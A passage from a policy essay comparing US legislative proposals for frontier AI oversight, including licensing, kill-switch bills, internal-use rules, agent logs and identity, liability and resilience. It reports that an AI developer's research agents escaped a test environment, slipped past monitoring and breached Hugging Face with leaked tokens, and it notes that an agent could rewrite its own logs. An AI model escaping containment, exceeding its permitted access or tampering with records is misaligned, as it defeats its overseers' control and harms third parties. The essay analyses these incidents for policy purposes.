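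The free-market R Street Institute opposed both the use of export controls here and how officials applied them. It argues that all software has flaws that need patching, so a newly found flaw in an AI model is not a national security crisis. The comparison is only partly right, because a flaw in a model's safeguards lets a user harm someone else, whereas a flaw in ordinary software mainly endangers its users. But R Street is right to worry, as Anthropic did, about a government that can recall a model over any bypass. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that limits on the government's power to punish AI companies are as urgent as limits on the companies.

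There are options between a general licence and no power at all.

| Position | Who can stop a release | Protection against abuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The government, under a statute | Independent testing, rules against favouritism | Depends on who picks the testers |
| Center for American Progress | The president, temporarily | Disclosure, courts, possible override by Congress | Congress may be slow or loyal to the president |
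| Compulsory testing without a veto | Nobody | A deadline, after which the developer may release | A dangerous model can still go on sale |
| No licensing | Nobody in advance | Officials have little power to abuse | Action may come after the harm |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the third option. The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. It couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute warns that such a requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. A deadline protects companies from an endless review, but it also favors developers whose models are too complicated to test in time.

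### Rules for a fair refusal

Many critics of the June directive objected more to the procedure than to the idea of oversight. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose writer had supported every serious attempt at reviewable AI oversight, criticized officials for picking "the fastest and least answerable instrument". War on the Rocks, a national security publication, blamed the lack of a trusted process to evaluate the claim and choose a proportionate remedy.

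If a law combining these proposals had been in force on June 12, the Commerce Department would have given Anthropic the Amazon report and written reasons. A temporary order could have covered only cybersecurity requests, which Fable 5 could have passed to the older Opus 4.8. The order would have expired after 14 days unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it. Anthropic needed roughly that long to train its new classifier, so the country would have had similar protection against the reported bypass, and millions of people could have kept using the model for other work.

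A narrow order would have been too weak if officials had evidence of something worse, such as a foreign group copying the model. They could then have shown the judge that evidence in private. The public would still have learned that an order existed, how long it would last and what kind of risk it addressed.

Hurel would also apply familiar security principles to the government's own access, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it when the work is done. She asks whether 30 days of early access is the minimum a cyber review needs, or just the period officials and companies could agree on. Formal standards take years, so she suggests starting with basic disclosure of what triggers a review and what an organization must do to count as trusted.

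The companies' own programmes need some of the same protections, although the Constitution doesn't require them. A rejected applicant would benefit most from a specific reason and a second reviewer. However, a criminal could use a full explanation to prepare a better application. An outside reviewer who sees the whole file could correct mistakes without revealing how the checks work, and this would cost little as long as only the advanced tiers require a detailed review.

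## Where else could the controls be placed?

Fairer rules for refusing customers would still not cover incidents that involve no customer. In the 2025 espionage campaign, outsiders misused Claude through accounts that Anthropic could ban once it noticed them. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's own agents escaped a test, so there was no customer to refuse. By late 2026, members of Congress had proposed controls at almost every other point, from the training of a model to the website an agent visits. A good first test of each proposal is whether it would have caught either incident, although a control that would have missed both could still prevent something worse.

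### Before training or release

The earliest place to intervene is before a company trains the model. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, two members of Congress, would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also ban "artificial superintelligence", with up to 20 years in prison for anyone who tried to get around the ban. Their summary of the bill doesn't include a bill number.

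Their definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet this definition, while a defence lawyer could point out that the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

A pause that began early enough would have prevented both incidents, because nobody would have trained the models involved. It would also have prevented every legitimate use of those models. The bill would make an international ban the aim of US policy, but the pause itself wouldn't bind developers abroad, so the espionage group might have waited for a Chinese model. The case for a pause therefore depends on much greater dangers than these two incidents.

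A bipartisan group of senators wants to intervene later, at release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models, subject to a challenge in federal court. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to ask for proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

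Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, and neither incident involved those. A power over releases would also not cover models that a company never intends to release, and one such model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would give an independent evaluator 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department after finding an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency or official could suspend its development, deployment or internal use.

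Under that rule, the Commerce Department would probably have needed a judge's approval to cut off Fable 5 in June. It would have had trouble getting that approval for a bypass that exposed a few minor flaws. The draft would also have done little about either incident, since nobody reported harm close to the threshold.

The evaluators are another weak point. AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants more work would still have a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

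### Inside the company

Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence for this, because OpenAI's research agents were working under looser limits than its customers. Other companies may have a similar gap. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed."

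IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* explains that three sets of rules, including the EU's code of practice, already require frontier developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on their safeguards. A report can reveal a weak safeguard, but it doesn't by itself make a company stop a dangerous test. Duties that begin when a company puts a model on the market may not apply to a model it keeps for its own staff.

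Several proposals go beyond reports. In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organizations in asking Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before internal use. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called for mandatory incident reporting, with officials able to investigate serious cases. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary.

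A more specific legal rule might have prevented the breach by requiring developers to stop a test whenever a monitor found agents communicating or moving outside their permitted area, and to restart only after someone independent of the test had found the cause. OpenAI received such a warning two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, and staff let the test continue. Under this rule they would have had to stop the test, although the reviewer might still have missed the flaw that later let the agents out.

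The developer would bear nearly all the burden of such a rule. False alarms would leave expensive chips idle and delay research, so companies would have a reason to make their monitors less sensitive. A regulator would need to check both the monitors and how companies respond to their warnings. The rule would not affect an outsider misusing the company's API.

### Ordering a model to stop

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a response in proportion to the danger,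 from suspending an account to shutting the model down.

Under the bill, officials would have to consider milder measures when they write the detailed rules, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving essential services to an earlier version. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

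The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during red-teaming "or other structured testing", and that the breach began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could dispute both points. The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A smaller share of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general sale two days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines.

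The revenue test could cause more trouble. The bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that would exempt every new model, since a model launched in 2026 earned nothing in 2025. Officials could fix this, because the bill lets them update its definitions every year.

A company also has to notice an incident before anyone can order it to stop. OpenAI could have switched off its own agents at any time, but its staff found the stolen credentials a week after the attack had ended. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts without being ordered to. An emergency power would be most useful if a company knew about a danger and refused to act, or if several companies had to stop at once.

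The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes a broader emergency power. The July version would let the commerce secretary restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | Homeland Security secretary | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
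| What must have happened | A covered incident | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic threat |
| Models used only inside the company | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Latest reported stage | House Homeland Security Committee, November | House Energy and Commerce Committee | Circulating among lawmakers, October |

Provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, and the government would have to justify them at a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for its orders. The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not have prevented the June directive against Anthropic, because the Commerce Department's letter cited military-intelligence uses instead.

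The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report a loss of control, which probably includes the Hugging Face breach. But the Act applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's law. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. Trahan's summary mentions a power to raise the threshold but not to lower it.

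LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties. The July version of the bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. According to a summary that Trahan published on November 19, the bill would now keep stricter state laws, but no revised text had appeared by the end of the month. Lieu wants his own bill passed before this Congress ends in early January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

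### Keeping track of agents

Controls can also apply to the organization running an agent. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 3. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the bill would give NIST a year to write standards for using agents securely. Organizations would keep an up-to-date inventory of all their agents and tamper-proof logs of what each one did. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push federal contractors bidding for new work to meet them.

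One common way to protect a log is to chain its entries together. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different string. Each new hash covers both the latest entry and the previous hash:

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*)

Here *eₙ* is the latest entry and *H* is the hash function. If an agent later rewrites an old entry, every hash after it stops matching. The agent could recalculate them all, so the organization has to keep copies of recent hashes somewhere the agent can't reach. The organization can then tell that someone changed the record, but not whether an entry was true when the agent wrote it.

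At OpenAI, protected logs might have made it quicker to work out what the agents had done, but somebody would still have had to read them in time. An inventory of agents could have helped a target of the espionage campaign, because a company that knows which agents it runs can treat other automated activity on its network as suspicious. However, attackers may disguise their agents as ordinary employees.

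### Making platforms admit agents

Websites today generally decide whether to admit agents, which is why Amazon could threaten Perplexity with legal action over its browser. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would reverse this for the largest platforms. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the June 29 discussion draft would require platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers to let users send an agent of their choice. An Amazon customer could have any registered agent do the shopping. Amazon's own assistant, if the customer used it instead, would have to serve the customer's interests rather than Amazon's.

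Goodman compares the bill to a 1968 ruling that required American telephone monopolies to let customers attach their own devices to the network. The bill is meant to promote competition among agents, not to protect against hackers, but it still needs a way to keep out bad agents.

According to the Office of Sen. Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, an agent's provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which evaluates the agent within 180 days. The FTC can also authorize private certifiers and remove providers that break the rules. Agents must avoid foreseeable harm to the user, keep real-time records and get the user's permission before passing their authority to another agent. Users can't waive these duties.

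A platform could still refuse an agent for security reasons, but it would have to file its security standards publicly, explain the refusal and give the provider about 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could then appeal to the FTC. Security researchers rejected by Anthropic or OpenAI have no comparable right to an explanation and an outside appeal.

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee and warns that mandated access could give attackers more ways into a platform. Goodman doubts that anyone can yet produce the records the bill would require, because an agent's stated reasoning does not reliably explain why it acted.

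### How could an agent prove whom it works for?

The bill would have NIST find or develop technical standards for delegating authority to an agent and cancelling it. Suppose a shopper wants an agent to buy running shoes for less than $100. A system built from existing security methods could work like this:

1. The agent's provider registers with the FTC and creates a pair of keys. The agent uses a secret private key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key.
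2. The shopper logs in to the shop and approves a permission file. It names the agent's public key, the type of purchase, the $100 limit and an expiry date. The shop signs the file so nobody can alter it unnoticed.
3. The agent finds a pair for $80. It sends the shop an order with the permission file attached, and signs the order with its private key.
4. The shop checks both signatures, the provider's registration, the price, the expiry date and whether the shopper has withdrawn permission.
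5. If every check passes, the shop accepts the order and records it. Once the shopper withdraws permission, the agent's next order fails.

Someone who stole only the permission file couldn't use it, because they couldn't sign an order. This would improve on ordinary access tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used tokens that people had published by accident. Tokens tied to private keys would have blocked that route, although the agents also exploited flaws in the site's software.

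These checks can't show that an agent is doing what its user wants. If a web page tricks the agent into buying the wrong shoes for $80, the order still passes, though the spending limit caps the loss. The system also wouldn't stop an agent that operates the shopper's own browser without declaring itself, a case the bill doesn't address. It would have made no difference to the hackers in the espionage campaign, who weren't asking their targets for permission.

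### Paying for the harm

The controls discussed so far are rules that companies must follow in advance. Liability leaves the choices to companies but makes them pay if those choices hurt someone. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat floated draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

A company that thinks only about money will take a precaution if

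*C* < *q* · Δ*p* · *H*.

*C* is the cost of the precaution, Δ*p* is how much it lowers the chance of harm, *H* is the size of the harm, and *q* is the share of that harm victims can expect to recover from the company. Suppose a $1 million precaution cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 3% to 1%. It prevents $2 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But if victims would recover only a quarter of their losses, the precaution reduces the company's expected liability by $500,000, so the company has a reason to skip the precaution.

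Hugging Face would have had a fairly good chance of recovering its losses, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents did the damage and has published a technical account of it. A victim of the espionage campaign would have to learn which model the hackers had used and show that better safeguards would have stopped them. Anthropic could reply that the hackers were to blame. Liability therefore looks more useful against a developer's own carelessness than against misuse by customers.

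Even honest users will have disputes over who pays. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than they expected. The AI AGENT Act doesn't settle whether the user, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's provider should bear the loss. No liability rule would be enough for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the liable company owns.

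### Repairing the targets

Society can also make attacks less damaging, whoever carries them out. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For software, resilience includes fixing flaws quickly, keeping backups and limiting how far an intruder can get with one stolen password.

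In the simple repair model used earlier to value a head start, doubling the speed of repairs helps as much as doubling the head start. With a five-month lead, fixing half the remaining flaws every month instead of every two months would cut the share still open from about 18% to 3%. Faster repair also protects against open-weight models, which no provider can switch off. It could have helped in both incidents, since each involved exploiting flaws in the target's systems.

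Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. If so, defenders may be slow too. The volunteers who asked Anthropic to send them fewer bug reports needed more time and help, which finding flaws faster didn't provide. Other harms are harder to address than software flaws, because a hospital can't protect its patients from a new virus with an overnight update.

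Each approach also burdens different people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the argument that rules on models concentrate the burden on developers and leave users free, and adds that rules on uses can be just as burdensome, often more so. The table compares the approaches for the two kinds of incident.

| Control | Outsider misusing an API | Developer's agents escaping a test | Main gap | Who pays first |
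|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access gating | Can end access once the provider notices | No customer to refuse | Open-weight models, borrowed accounts | Providers and the users they check |
| Approval before training or release | Helps if reviewers foresee the misuse | Helps only if it covers training and testing | Developers abroad | Developers, and users who wait |
| Rules on internal use | No effect | Could have stopped the test after a warning | Depends on good monitoring | Developers |
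| Emergency shutdown | Adds little to a ban | Works only after detection | Often too late to prevent harm | Developers, and customers who lose service |
| Agent inventories and logs | May help targets spot intruders | Preserve evidence | Attackers won't list their agents | Organizations running agents |
| Verified agent identity | Little effect | Makes some stolen tokens useless | Flaws that bypass the login | Websites and agent providers |
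| Mandated access for users' agents | Not designed for this | Not designed for this | May give attackers new ways in | Large platforms and agent providers |
| Liability | Hard for victims to prove | Easier, since the developer is known | Losses too large for the company to pay | Victims, until they win |
| Faster repair | Leaves fewer flaws to exploit | Leaves fewer flaws to exploit | Slow owners, biological threats | Software owners and maintainers |
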